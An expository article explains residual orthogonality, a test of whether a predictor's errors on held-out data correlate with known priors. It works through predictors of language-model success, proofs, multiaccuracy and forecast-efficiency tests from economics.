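# Residual orthogonality: testing whether a predictor's errors are uncorrelated with known priors

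## The test: comparing a predictor's errors with what was already known

Residual orthogonality is a check on a model that makes predictions. It tests whether the model's errors on data not used in training rise or fall with some simple fact known beforehand. If they do, the predictions could usually have been better. The check got its name in work in which one model predicts whether another, a language model, will answer a question correctly. The language model is called the *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for whatever does the acting, and the question or prompt is called the *query*. A policy may be a finished product or a checkpoint, which is a copy saved partway through training.

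Such predictions are useful because running language models costs money. A router is a program that picks a model for each incoming query. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a router's main purpose as finding the cheapest model that can answer correctly, which requires estimating which models can. Testing models also costs money. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026*, entrants submit programs that estimate the probability that a given AI system will answer a given benchmark item correctly, without running the system on that item.

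A predictor can achieve a respectable average score by learning only that strong policies solve most queries and weak ones fail most. Such a predictor is useless for working out which of two queries a given policy can solve, which may be what the team that built it wanted to know.

Some evidence supports this worry. Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, entered the competition with a predictor that consults Claude Opus 5.5. On four of five large benchmarks, Claude's estimates accounted for 69 to 91% of the differences in accuracy between AI systems, but its ratings of the questions accounted for only 7 to 42% of the differences between questions. Claude was answering from general knowledge, so these results give little evidence of what a predictor trained on the task would learn. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) is more relevant to that case.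 It reports that current routers tend to learn broad patterns of which models are capable but struggle to learn which model will get a particular query right.

### Shortcuts

In machine learning, an easy rule that stands in for the intended one is called a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding test conditions. One of its examples is a network that identifies cows by the grass they stand on, and so fails to recognize a cow on a beach.

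A medical study offers a closer parallel to the case of policies and queries. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from two hospital systems, one with 34.2% of X-rays positive for pneumonia and the other with 1.2%. They also tested a rule that ignored the images and ranked every case by its hospital system's average pneumonia rate. The rule reached an AUC of 0.861. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.) The trained network reached 0.931 on the same test set, but only 0.815 on X-rays from a third hospital system. The network could easily have learned to tell where an image came from, since a second network trained to do so was right more than 99.9% of the time for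 both of the original systems.

A policy's average success rate plays the same role as the hospital's pneumonia rate. But unlike grass, which is not part of a cow, a policy's general strength does affect whether it will solve the next query, so a perfect predictor would use it. For predictors of this kind, a *shortcut* is therefore an easy regularity, such as a policy's average success, that lowers the training loss (the measure of error that training tries to minimise) without the predictor learning how a given policy will do on a given query. Using the regularity is a problem only when the predictor learns nothing else.

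Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) introduced the name "residual orthogonality" and the two-correlation form of the check in *V0*, to test whether their predictor of policies' success had fallen back on shortcuts. The idea is older. *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* (2019) describes the standard test of an economic forecaster as a check for zero correlation between forecast errors and information the forecaster already had. *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (2025) counts a 1969 chapter by the economists Mincer and Zarnowitz among the seminal works on evaluating forecasts.

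### Outcomes, errors and priors

The *outcome*, y, records whether the policy solved the query. For a single attempt, it is 1 or 0. For several attempts, it can be the success rate, from 0 to 1. The Stanford competition treats three attempts at an item as three separate outcomes, while Zhang and colleagues average ten attempts into one.

The predictor's output, ŷ, is a number between 0 and 1, and the *error* is prediction minus outcome:

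$$e = \hat{y} - y$$

A positive error means that the predictor overrated the policy, and a negative error means that it underrated the policy. Statisticians usually define a residual with the opposite sign. Their convention would reverse the sign of every correlation below without changing its size.

A predictor also needs some description of the policy. V0 gets a *context*, C, which is a list of queries that the policy has attempted in the past together with the outcomes. The *context prior* is the policy's average success rate over its past queries. If there are N of them, with outcomes y₁ to y_N, then

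$$\mu(C) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} y_j$$

The *difficulty prior* is the same sort of average taken over policies. If M policies have attempted query x, and y_k is now the outcome for the k-th of them, then

$$D(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} y_k$$

A high value of D(x) means an easy query, so the name is slightly misleading. Wang and colleagues instead define difficulty as the fraction of models that fail the query, so a correlation with their measure has the opposite sign.

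μ(C) does not depend on the query, and D(x) does not depend on the policy. Neither has to be an input to the predictor, since the person running the check can compute both from the records. V0, for instance, takes the text of the query and the policy's context as inputs, but not D(x).

### Two policies and two queries

A small example shows how this fits together. It has two policies, one weak and one strong, and two queries, A and B. All four policy-query pairs are equally common. The table gives each pair's true success rate, the share of attempts that would succeed in the long run.

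| | Query A | Query B | Context prior μ(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak policy | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Strong policy | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Difficulty prior D(x) | 0.55 | 0.45 | overall average 0.5 |

The priors are the row and column averages. The weak policy's prior is (0.5 + 0.1)/2 = 0.3, and the strong policy's is (0.6 + 0.8)/2 = 0.7. Query A's prior is (0.5 + 0.6)/2 = 0.55, and query B's is (0.1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.45.

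The natural way to estimate each entry in the table from the priors is to start from the overall average of 0.5, then add how much better or worse the policy is than average and how much easier or harder the query is than average. This gives μ(C) + D(x) − 0.5. The *interaction* is the true rate minus this estimate, the part of a policy's success on a query that adding the two priors does not explain.

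| Pair | True rate | μ(C) + D(x) − 0.5 | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, A | 0.5 | 0.3 + 0.55 − 0.5 = 0.35 | +0.15 |
| Weak, B | 0.1 | 0.3 + 0.45 − 0.5 = 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Strong, A | 0.6 | 0.7 + 0.55 − 0.5 = 0.75 | −0.15 |
| Strong, B | 0.8 | 0.7 + 0.45 − 0.5 = 0.65 | +0.15 |

The interaction is large enough to reverse the queries' order of difficulty for the strong policy. B is slightly harder than A on average, but the strong policy does better on B. Perhaps B needs a technique that the strong policy has learned well and the weak one has barely learned, while both are unreliable on A.

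The Stanford competition ranks entries by the Brier score, the average squared error against outcomes of 0 or 1, where lower is better. A predictor that outputs 0.5 for everything scores 0.25. One that takes the shortcut of outputting μ(C), ignoring the query, scores 0.21. For the weak policy it predicts 0.3, so its squared error is 0.7² on the 30% of attempts that succeed and 0.3² on the 70% that fail. The strong policy, with the rates reversed, gives the same score. A predictor that knew all four true rates would score 0.185, the best possible average, because single attempts involve luck. The shortcut therefore achieves more than three fifths of the possible improvement over 0.25 without using the query. Adding the difficulty prior, as in the table, lowers the score only to 0.2075, and the remaining gap to 0.185 is due to the interaction.

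The missing part could matter a lot to a router. Based on μ(C) alone, the strong policy leads by 0.4 on every query, but its actual lead is 0.1 on A and 0.7 on B. If the strong policy costs several times as much to run, it might make sense to send A to the weak policy and B to the strong one, but a predictor that outputs μ(C) gives the router no reason to treat the two queries differently.

### The two correlations

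The test needs a measure of whether errors and priors move together, and the basic one is *covariance*. To compute it, we subtract the average error from each error and the average prior from each prior, multiply the two differences in each pair, and average the products. Covariance is positive if large errors tend to go with large priors, negative if large errors tend to go with small priors, and zero if there is neither tendency.

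The predictor that outputs 0.5 for every pair has errors, relative to the true rates, of 0 for the weak policy on A, +0.4 for the weak policy on B, −0.1 for the strong policy on A and −0.3 for the strong policy on B. These errors average zero. The context prior is 0.2 below its average for the weak policy and 0.2 above it for the strong one. Multiplying each error by the prior's deviation from its average gives 0, −0.08, −0.02 and −0.06, so the covariance is −0.16/4 = −0.04. It is negative because this predictor overrates the weak policy and underrates the strong one.

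The size of a covariance depends on how widely the two quantities vary, so we can't judge from −0.04 alone how strongly the errors and the context prior are related. *Pearson correlation* removes this dependence by dividing the covariance by both standard deviations (the usual measure of spread), which gives a number between −1 and 1. The context prior has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the errors have one of about 0.255, so the correlation is −0.04/(0.2 × 0.255), or about −0.78. If the errors were measured against single attempts scored 0 or 1, the correlation would be only −0.40, because luck in the individual outcomes would spread the errors out more while the covariance stayed at −0.04.

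*Spearman correlation*, written ρ, is the Pearson correlation of the values' ranks. A value's rank is its place in the order from smallest to largest, and tied values share the average of their places. Only the order matters, so a few extreme values cannot dominate the result. In the example, the errors have ranks 3 and 4 for the weak policy and 2 and 1 for the strong one. The context priors have ranks 1.5, 1.5, 3.5 and 3.5, so ρ is about −0.89.

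This is the version that Zhang and colleagues chose. Their two quantities, computed over all the test pairs at once, are

$$\text{context residual} = \rho\big(\hat{y} - y,\ \mu(C)\big)$$

$$\text{query residual} = \rho\big(\hat{y} - y,\ D(x)\big)$$

Despite their names, both are correlations, not residuals, and each is a single number for the whole test set. *Residual orthogonality* means that the errors are uncorrelated with the chosen priors. In this form of the check, that means both correlations are zero, or close enough to zero given the amount of data.

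"Orthogonal" here means only "uncorrelated". The term comes from geometry, where it means "at right angles". Suppose the errors and the priors are each written as a list with one number per test pair, and each list's average is subtracted from its entries. Each list is then an arrow in a space with one dimension per pair, and the two arrows are at right angles exactly when the covariance is zero. With Spearman correlation, the same is true of the lists of ranks.

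The query side of the check gives a less clear result for the predictor that always outputs 0.5. The covariance of its errors with D(x) is −0.0025, which is small mainly because A and B differ so little in average difficulty, and the Pearson correlation is about −0.20. The Spearman correlation is exactly 0, even though the predictor's output doesn't depend on the query.

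## Why an ideal predictor's errors are uncorrelated with its inputs

An *ideal predictor* outputs the true average outcome given its inputs. The check relies on a fact from probability theory, that such a predictor's errors have zero correlation with anything calculated from those inputs. If a predictor's errors do correlate with such a quantity, a simple correction makes the predictor more accurate.

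### The proof

Let z stand for everything the predictor receives. For V0, z is the query's text together with the context. The ideal predictor is

$$f(z) = \mathbb{E}[y \mid z]$$

where 𝔼 means the long-run average and the vertical bar means "given". This predictor still makes errors, because a policy with a true success rate of 0.1 on some query will occasionally solve it.

Let g be any function of z, meaning a number that depends on the inputs and on nothing else. The claim is that

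$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(z) - y)\,g(z)\big] = 0$$

The proof takes the average in two stages. First, hold the inputs fixed at a single value of z. Then f(z) and g(z) are fixed numbers and only the outcome y varies, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(z) - y)\,g(z) \mid z\big] = \big(f(z) - \mathbb{E}[y \mid z]\big)\,g(z) = 0$$

The bracket is zero because f(z) is by definition the average outcome at z. Every term in the average over all values of z is therefore zero, so that average is zero too.

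In the example with two policies and two queries, the ideal prediction for the weak policy on query B is 0.1. The policy succeeds on 10% of attempts, giving an error of −0.9, and fails on 90%, giving an error of +0.1. The average error is therefore 0.1 × (−0.9) + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0. Multiplying both errors by the weak policy's context prior, 0.3, leaves the average at zero, and the same is true for the other three policy-query pairs.

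Setting g to the constant 1 shows that the average error is zero. The covariance of the error with any g(z) is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Both terms are zero, so the covariance is zero, and so is the Pearson correlation.

The function g could be the context prior, its square, the length of the query or the prediction itself. It can't be the outcome, because the outcome is not an input. An ideal predictor's errors correlate negatively with the outcomes whenever outcomes depend partly on luck, because a success lowers the error and a failure raises it. Zero correlation also doesn't mean that the errors are independent of the inputs. When the prediction is 0.5, every error on a single attempt is +0.5 or −0.5, and when the prediction is 0.1, most errors are only +0.1. The average error is zero in both cases, but the spread is different.

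### The geometric picture

The proof also has a geometric version, which treats functions as arrows, as we did earlier with the lists of errors and priors. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) defines the inner product of two functions as the average of their product, so the functions are orthogonal when this average is zero.

We can picture the functions of z as a flat surface, where each point is a predictor that uses only z. The outcomes are a point off the surface, because they depend partly on luck, which does not depend on z. The ideal predictor is the point on the surface closest to the outcomes, called their *projection* onto the surface. The line joining the two points represents the ideal predictor's errors. It meets the surface at a right angle, so the errors are orthogonal to every function of z.

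Pythagoras's theorem then splits the squared error of any other predictor h(z) into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(h - y)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(h - f)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(f - y)^2]$$

To check this algebraically, we can write h − y as (h − f) + (f − y) and expand the square. The cross term is twice the average of (f − y)(h − f), which is zero because h − f is a function of z. For the shortcut of predicting μ(C) in the example, the split is 0.21 = 0.025 + 0.185, where 0.025 is the added error from ignoring the query and 0.185 is due to luck.

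### Correcting a predictor whose errors correlate with something

Now take a predictor h whose error e has a non-zero covariance with some quantity g. Subtract a multiple b of g, measured from its average, to get the new prediction h − b(g − 𝔼[g]). The new mean squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}[e^2] - 2b\,\mathrm{Cov}(e, g) + b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(g)$$

where Var(g) is the variance of g, the square of its standard deviation. For small b of the same sign as the covariance, the middle term outweighs the last one and the squared error falls. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives the best multiple and the amount it saves:

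$$b = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(e, g)}{\mathrm{Var}(g)}, \qquad \text{saving} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(e, g)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(g)} = r^2\,\mathrm{Var}(e)$$

Here r is the Pearson correlation between e and g, so r² is the fraction of the errors' variance that the correction removes. The correction removes only 1% of the variance when r is 0.1, and 16% when r is 0.4.

The table shows three corrections applied in turn to the predictor that always outputs 0.5, which starts with a Brier score of 0.25. In the last row, g equals +1 for the weak policy on A and the strong policy on B, and −1 for the other two pairs.

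| Quantity g | Cov(e, g) | Var(g) | Best b | Saving | New Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context prior μ(C) | −0.04 | 0.04 | −1 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Difficulty prior D(x) | −0.0025 | 0.0025 | −1 | 0.0025 | 0.2075 |
| Interaction pattern | −0.15 | 1 | −0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.185 |

The first correction adds μ(C) − 0.5 to the constant 0.5, giving μ(C). The second adds D(x) − 0.5, giving the additive estimate μ(C) + D(x) − 0.5. The errors of this estimate are uncorrelated with both priors, so only the interaction is left to correct.

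Only the ideal predictor passes for every possible g. If h differs from f, it fails for g = h − f, because the average of (h − y)(h − f) equals the average of (h − f)², which is positive.

A learning algorithm can find a useful g. *Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) trains a simple model, such as a decision tree, to predict another model's errors from its inputs. If the simple model succeeds, its output is used to adjust the predictions, and the process repeats. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Gopalan, Hu and colleagues, 2022) bounds the number of repetitions for a procedure of this kind. If g always lies between −1 and 1, and the average of e times g is at least 0.05 in size at every round, then each correction lowers the mean squared distance to the ideal predictor by at least 0.05², or 0.0025. That distance is at most 1 at the start, so the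 procedure stops after at most 400 corrections. If a correction pushes a prediction below 0 or above 1, moving it back to the nearest limit reduces the distance further.

### Multiaccuracy

Nobody can test every function g with a finite amount of data. Learning theorists instead choose a class of functions, written 𝒢 here, and require the errors to pass for that class. A predictor h is *multiaccurate* for 𝒢, with tolerance τ, if

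$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[(h(z) - y)\,g(z)\big]\,\Big| \le \tau \quad \text{for every } g \text{ in } \mathcal{G}$$

The definition comes from research on fairness. Kim and colleagues cite a study of three commercial systems that detected gender from face photographs. All three were right about 90% of the time overall, but accuracy differed by as much as 34% between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. To test for this sort of problem, let g be 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else. With τ = 0, multiaccuracy requires the group's average prediction to equal its average outcome. With a positive τ, the requirement is looser for small groups, because the group's errors are averaged over the whole population. If a group makes up 2% of the data, a tolerance of 0.01 allows an average error of 0.5 within it.

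The check in *V0* is roughly multiaccuracy for a class of two functions, μ(C) and D(x). The difference is that a constant offset in the errors doesn't affect their correlation with the priors. If a predictor is 0.1 too high everywhere but otherwise ideal, its errors have zero correlation with both priors, but the average of its error times μ(C) is 0.1 times the average of μ(C), which is not zero. Casacuberta and colleagues assume that the class contains the constant function 1, which rules out such an offset. With that function included and τ = 0, multiaccuracy means that the average error is zero and the errors have zero covariance with each prior.

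A more serious difference is that Zhang and colleagues use Spearman correlation, and the proof above does not cover ranks. For example, two equally common policies might solve 90% and 10% of all queries, and an ideal predictor might output 0.9 and 0.1. When each outcome is a single attempt, the error is usually −0.1 for the strong policy and +0.1 for the weak one. Rare, larger errors in the other direction bring each policy's average error to zero, but ranking mostly discards their size. The Pearson correlation with the context prior is therefore exactly 0, while the Spearman correlation is about −0.59. Averaging ten attempts into each outcome, as Zhang and colleagues do, reduces it to about −0.06. An ideal predictor can therefore fail the Spearman version of the check, and it can fail badly when outcomes are single attempts.

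### What a multiaccurate predictor shares with the ideal one

Casacuberta and colleagues point out that a multiaccurate predictor with τ = 0 and the ideal predictor have the same projection onto the *span* of the class, which is the set of all weighted sums of its functions. For the constant and the two priors, these sums have the form a + b·μ(C) + c·D(x). An ordinary linear regression of a predictor's predictions on the two priors computes the projection, because it finds the weighted sum closest to the predictions in squared error. If a predictor passes the check and has no constant offset, this regression gives the same fitted values for it as for the ideal predictor.

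We can split h and f each into a part inside the span and a part orthogonal to it. Multiaccuracy makes h − f orthogonal to the span, so the difference between the two inside parts must be orthogonal to the span too. That difference also lies inside the span, so it must be zero, and the inside parts are equal.

In the example, the ideal predictor's projection is μ(C) + D(x) − 0.5. The constant predictor fails because its projection is 0.5, which has no slope on either prior. Correcting it along both priors produced the ideal predictor's projection. Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, prove more generally that repeated corrections converge to a projection of the ideal predictor onto the span that the corrections generate. Outside that span, the predictors can differ in any way, which is one reason why Casacuberta and colleagues call multiaccuracy "rather weak" by itself.

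### The inputs must determine the prior

The proof covers only functions of the predictor's inputs. If the inputs do not determine the prior, even an ideal predictor's errors can correlate with it.

Suppose a predictor receives the text of the query but no context. In the example, the best it can do is output D(x), which is 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B. Relative to the true rates, its errors are +0.05 and +0.35 for the weak policy and −0.05 and −0.35 for the strong one. Their Pearson correlation with the context prior is −0.8. This correlation is a sign of missing information, and more training would not remove it, because the predictor cannot tell from the text which policy will attempt the query.

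Ye and Li produced the same effect in a simulation. The simulated outcome depended on five continuous variables and two yes-or-no variables, which they labeled gender and ethnicity. When they left those two variables out of a linear model, its average errors within the groups grew.

The correction argument still works here because it doesn't require g to be an input. Someone who has the context prior can add μ(C) − 0.5 to the query-only predictions and lower the Brier score from 0.2475 to 0.2075. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani, 2025) likewise notes that features used to remove bias from predictions need not be among those the original predictor used. A non-zero correlation therefore always means that the prior could improve the predictions, but it can occur even when nothing went wrong in training.

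V0 meets the condition only approximately, because it receives a sample of only 256 of the past outcomes behind the context prior. If the true success rate is near 0.5, the standard error of an estimate from that sample is about 0.03. Given this uncertainty, V0 does best to shift its estimate slightly towards the success rate of a typical policy, which makes the estimate slightly too high for the weakest policies and slightly too low for the strongest. This creates a small negative correlation between V0's errors and the context prior that training cannot remove.

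The difficulty prior is a less clear case. The text identifies the query, so D(x) is formally a function of the inputs. But V0 first uses an embedding model to turn the text into a list of 1,024 numbers, and Zhang and colleagues kept this model frozen during training. If an easy and a hard query have nearly identical embeddings, the later parts of V0 have little information to distinguish them. The resulting correlation between V0's errors and D(x) is a failure of learning if the embedding model counts as part of the predictor, and a result of missing information if it doesn't.

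### The data must be fresh

The proof uses averages over all the data that could arise, not over the training examples. Some common methods force the correlation to be zero on the training examples, even when the predictor is poor.

Take least squares, which fits a prediction of the form h(z) = w₁g₁(z) + … + w_d g_d(z) by choosing the weights that minimize the average squared error on n training examples. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each weight must be zero. For the weight on feature g_k, this *first-order condition* is

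$$\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(h(z_i) - y_i\big)\,g_k(z_i) = 0$$

This is the multiaccuracy condition with τ = 0, but using the training average instead of the true average. If one of the features is the constant 1, the average training error is also zero, so the training errors are uncorrelated with every included feature.

Logistic regression, a standard method for outcomes of 0 or 1, gives the same result. It passes the weighted sum t through a curve that keeps predictions between 0 and 1, h = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), and minimizes the average of log(1 + e^t) − yt. The derivative of this loss with respect to t is h − y. The derivative of t with respect to the weight on g_k is g_k, so by the chain rule the first-order condition is again

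$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(h(z_i) - y_i\big)\,g_k(z_i) = 0$$

Gopalan and colleagues prove this for a wide family of such models. They also cover training with a penalty of α times the sum of the weights' absolute values, in which case each average product is within α of zero.

None of this depends on whether the features are useful. Suppose the outcomes are coin flips unrelated to the context prior, but by luck the stronger policies get more successes in the training data, so least squares fits a slope of 0.3 on the prior. The training errors then have zero correlation with the prior, because the slope already accounts for the chance pattern. On fresh coin flips, the prediction still rises with the prior but the outcome does not. The mistake therefore shows up only in the fresh data, where the covariance between the errors and the prior has a magnitude of 0.3 times the prior's variance,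 or 0.012 if the variance is 0.04 as in the example.

*Ridge Boosting is Both Robust and Efficient* (Bruns-Smith, Xie and Feller, 2025) defines one multiaccuracy error for the sample and another for the population. Its method regresses any predictor's errors on a set of features, with a penalty on large weights, and adds the fitted errors to the predictions. As the penalty goes to zero, so does the sample multiaccuracy error, provided that no feature is a linear combination of the others. The population error needs a separate bound, which shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n) for d features and n examples.

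If a neural network does not contain the prior as an explicit feature, the first-order conditions don't force the correlation between its training errors and the prior to be exactly zero. But a large network can memorize its training outcomes, which makes its training errors close to zero and leaves hardly anything to correlate with the prior. The search for corrections has the same weakness, since a flexible enough model will find patterns in the noise of the errors it trains on. This is why Kim and colleagues specify a fresh sample for every round of their procedure.

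## What a non-zero correlation means

The sign of the correlation shows in which direction a predictor misuses a prior. To see why, we can split the covariance between the error and the context prior into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{y} - y,\ \mu) = \mathrm{Cov}(\hat{y}, \mu) - \mathrm{Cov}(y, \mu)$$

The first term on the right measures how strongly the predictions rise with the prior, and the second measures how strongly the outcomes do. If the difference is negative, the predictions rise less than the outcomes do, so the predictor gives the prior too little weight. A positive difference means it gives the prior too much weight. The same is true of the difficulty prior, with D(x) in place of μ(C).

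Pearson correlation always has the same sign as the covariance. Spearman correlation usually does too, though luck in single attempts can distort it.

### Too little weight and too much

In the example with two policies and two queries, the outcomes have a covariance of 0.04 with the context prior. Suppose a predictor has the form 0.5 + k(μ(C) − 0.5), where k sets how much the prediction changes with the prior. Its predictions have a covariance of 0.04k with the prior, so its errors have a covariance of 0.04(k − 1) with the prior.

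| Prediction | k | Covariance of error with μ(C) | Pearson correlation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every pair | 0 | −0.04 | −0.78 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 + 0.5(μ(C) − 0.5) | 0.5 | −0.02 | −0.53 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 + 1.5(μ(C) − 0.5) | 1.5 | +0.02 | +0.53 | 0.22 |

The rule in the last row exaggerates the difference between the policies. It predicts 0.2 for the weak policy and 0.8 for the strong one, but their true averages are 0.3 and 0.7. Because it underestimates the weak policy and overestimates the strong one, its errors rise with the prior.

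None of these predictors uses the query, so their errors all have a covariance of −0.0025 with D(x), the same as the constant prediction's errors. The exaggerated rule therefore gives one prior too much weight and the other too little.

In everyday language, a predictor relies on a shortcut when the shortcut influences it too much, and only a positive correlation fits that description. The constant prediction of 0.5 doesn't depend on the policy at all, yet its correlation of −0.78 is the largest in magnitude in the table. So a large context residual doesn't necessarily show "dependency on model identity", which is what Zhang and colleagues say it measures. Someone who saw only the magnitude might try to make the predictor depend less on the policy, when it needs to depend more.

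"Weight" here describes how the predictions behave, and the predictor need not compute μ(C). If it responded too strongly to some other sign of a capable policy, such as success on one famous benchmark, its errors would still rise with the prior.

When the two priors are correlated in the test data, neglecting one can make a predictor's errors correlate with the other. Suppose a router has been sending hard queries to strong policies, so that high μ(C) tends to go with low D(x). A predictor that outputs μ(C) and ignores difficulty will then overrate the strong policies, because they receive harder queries than usual. Its errors will correlate positively with the context prior, although the prior it neglects is difficulty. Regressing the errors on both priors at once can separate the two effects.

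### The same test in economics

Economists have interpreted forecast errors this way for decades. *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* (Muth, 1961) provided the theory behind their tests, proposing that firms' expectations are essentially the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory. Muth argued that if the theory predicted prices much better than firms did, an insider could profit from the difference, for example by speculating or selling forecasts, and competition would then remove the opportunity. Economists call such expectations *rational*, and forecasts based on them should have errors unrelated to anything the forecaster knew.

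Muth also modelled departures from this ideal by multiplying the weight on the latest event by a factor much like k in the table. The factor is above 1 if firms overreact to current information and below 1 if they underreact to it. He pointed out that the factor could instead be the fraction of firms that have the latest information, while the others use older information. The average expectation then underreacts even though no firm misuses what it knows.

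Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, tested forecasts by regressing the outcome on the forecast:

$$y = \alpha + \beta\,\hat{y} + v$$

The prior in this test is the forecast itself. The slope β equals 1 only when the errors are uncorrelated with the forecasts, because

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{y} - y,\ \hat{y}) = (1 - \beta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat{y})$$

A slope below 1 gives a positive covariance and means the forecasts vary too much. Mincer and Zarnowitz applied the test to business forecasts of US output, consumption, investment in plant and equipment, and industrial production, mostly for 1953 to 1963. All nine slopes were below 1. Eight were between 0.91 and 0.97, which they considered a minor problem, but the slope for plant and equipment was only 0.605. When the forecast for that series was a billion dollars higher, actual spending was on average only about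 600 million dollars higher. These estimates are rough because each forecast had only ten or eleven years of data.

They also divided the mean squared error into three parts. One comes from a constant offset, one from a slope other than 1, and the rest is what remains after a linear correction:

$$\mathbb{E}[(\hat{y} - y)^2] = \big(\mathbb{E}[\hat{y} - y]\big)^2 + (1 - \beta)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat{y}) + \mathrm{Var}(v)$$

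For the exaggerated rule, β is 2/3 and the variance of the predictions is 0.09. The three parts are therefore 0, 0.01 and 0.21, which add up to the rule's Brier score of 0.22. Moving each prediction a third of the way towards 0.5 would remove the 0.01.

This regression cannot detect a problem with a constant prediction of 0.5, because a constant has zero covariance with everything, including its own errors. To detect this failure, the test needs information beyond the forecast itself. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, calls a forecast efficient if it contains all the information available when the forecaster made it. Since nobody can list all that information, he tested a weaker condition based only on past forecasts, which requires both errors and revisions to be uncorrelated with earlier revisions. If a forecaster who raises a forecast usually has to raise it again later, the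 first increase was too small. Nordhaus found positively correlated revisions in 50 of 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices.

### Average forecasts that move too little

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, related errors to revisions directly. Their data came from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which collects predictions from US economists every quarter. They took the average forecast of inflation over the current and next three quarters, and compared its eventual error with how much it had just changed. In the order used here, prediction minus outcome, their regression is

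$$F_t - \pi = a + b\,(F_t - F_{t-1}) + \text{noise}$$

where π is the inflation that actually occurred, F_t is the average forecast in quarter t, and F_{t−1} is the previous quarter's average forecast for the same period. For 1969 to 2010 they estimated b at −1.23, with a standard error of 0.50. (They defined the error as outcome minus prediction, so their own figure is +1.23.) For every percentage point by which the average forecast had just risen, it tended to end up another 1.23 points too low.

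They showed that this can happen when every forecaster is rational. In one model, a fraction λ of forecasters learn nothing new in a given quarter and keep their old forecasts, while the others become fully informed. Suppose the average forecast is 2% and news arrives that justifies 4%. If λ is 0.55, the 45% who hear the news move to 4% and the average rises to 2.9%. It has risen by 0.9 points and is still 1.1 points too low, a ratio of about −1.2. In general

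$$b = -\frac{\lambda}{1 - \lambda}$$

so the estimate of −1.23 implies a λ of about 0.55, or six to seven months between updates for a typical forecaster. A second model, in which everyone gets new but noisy information each quarter, leads to the same regression. The estimate then implies that forecasters give new information a little less than half the weight it would deserve if it were free of noise.

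This is consistent with the proof that an ideal predictor's errors are uncorrelated with its inputs, because the average revision is not an input. Forecasters in the survey do not see the average when they submit their own forecasts, but someone who sees it afterwards can use it to adjust the average forecast. Coibion and Gorodnichenko cite work by Crowe showing that this kind of adjustment would have reduced the mean squared error of average forecasts by about 5% between 2007 and 2009.

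Coibion and Gorodnichenko first tried four other variables that earlier studies had found to predict forecast errors: past inflation, interest rates, oil prices and unemployment. All four predicted the errors, but only unemployment still had a significant effect once the regression included the revision. They warn that a researcher who tries enough variables is bound to find one that correlates with the errors, so it helps to have a theory that implies which variable to test and what sign to expect. The published version of the paper, Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), reports pervasive evidence of slow-moving information in both US and international data.

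### Individual forecasts that move too far

In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (2020), Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues ran the regression on average forecasts and then on individual forecasters, comparing each person's error with that person's own revision. They used 22 forecast series from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and Blue Chip, a survey of large financial institutions. The coefficient was negative for the average forecasts in 17 of the 22 series, meaning those forecasts moved too little, and positive for individual forecasts in 14, meaning those moved too far. The table gives some results from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, with signs converted.

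| Forecast of | Coefficient for the average | Coefficient for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal GDP | −0.56 | +0.22 |
| State and local government consumption | −0.63 | +0.43 |
| Unemployment | −0.82 | −0.34 |
| Federal government consumption | +0.43 | +0.59 |
| Interest rate on top-rated corporate bonds | +0.01 | +0.22 |

The first two rows show the most surprising pattern, in which individual forecasters overreact but their average forecast underreacts. Bordalo and colleagues explain it with a model in which each forecaster sees a different noisy signal of the truth and responds to it too strongly. Suppose all forecasters start at 2%, and the signals are noisy enough that the best response is to move 40% of the way to the signal, but everyone moves 60% of the way. Their reaction is then 50% too strong, which is about the size that Bordalo and colleagues estimate on average.

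A forecaster whose signal is 6% then raises her forecast by 2.4 points to 4.4%. The best estimate given that signal is 3.6%, so she is on average 0.8 points too high, and the individual coefficient is 0.8/2.4, or about +0.33. If the truth is 4%, the noise cancels across many forecasters, so the average signal is 4% and the average forecast rises by 1.2 points to 3.2%. That is 0.8 points too low, which gives a coefficient of about −0.67. The average moves too little because each forecaster still treats her signal as noisy, while the average signal has almost no noise.

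The correlation between errors and a prior may have a different sign for an average of several predictors of policies' success than for each predictor alone. If the predictors use different samples of a policy's past outcomes, their average could give the prior too little weight even though each predictor gives it too much.

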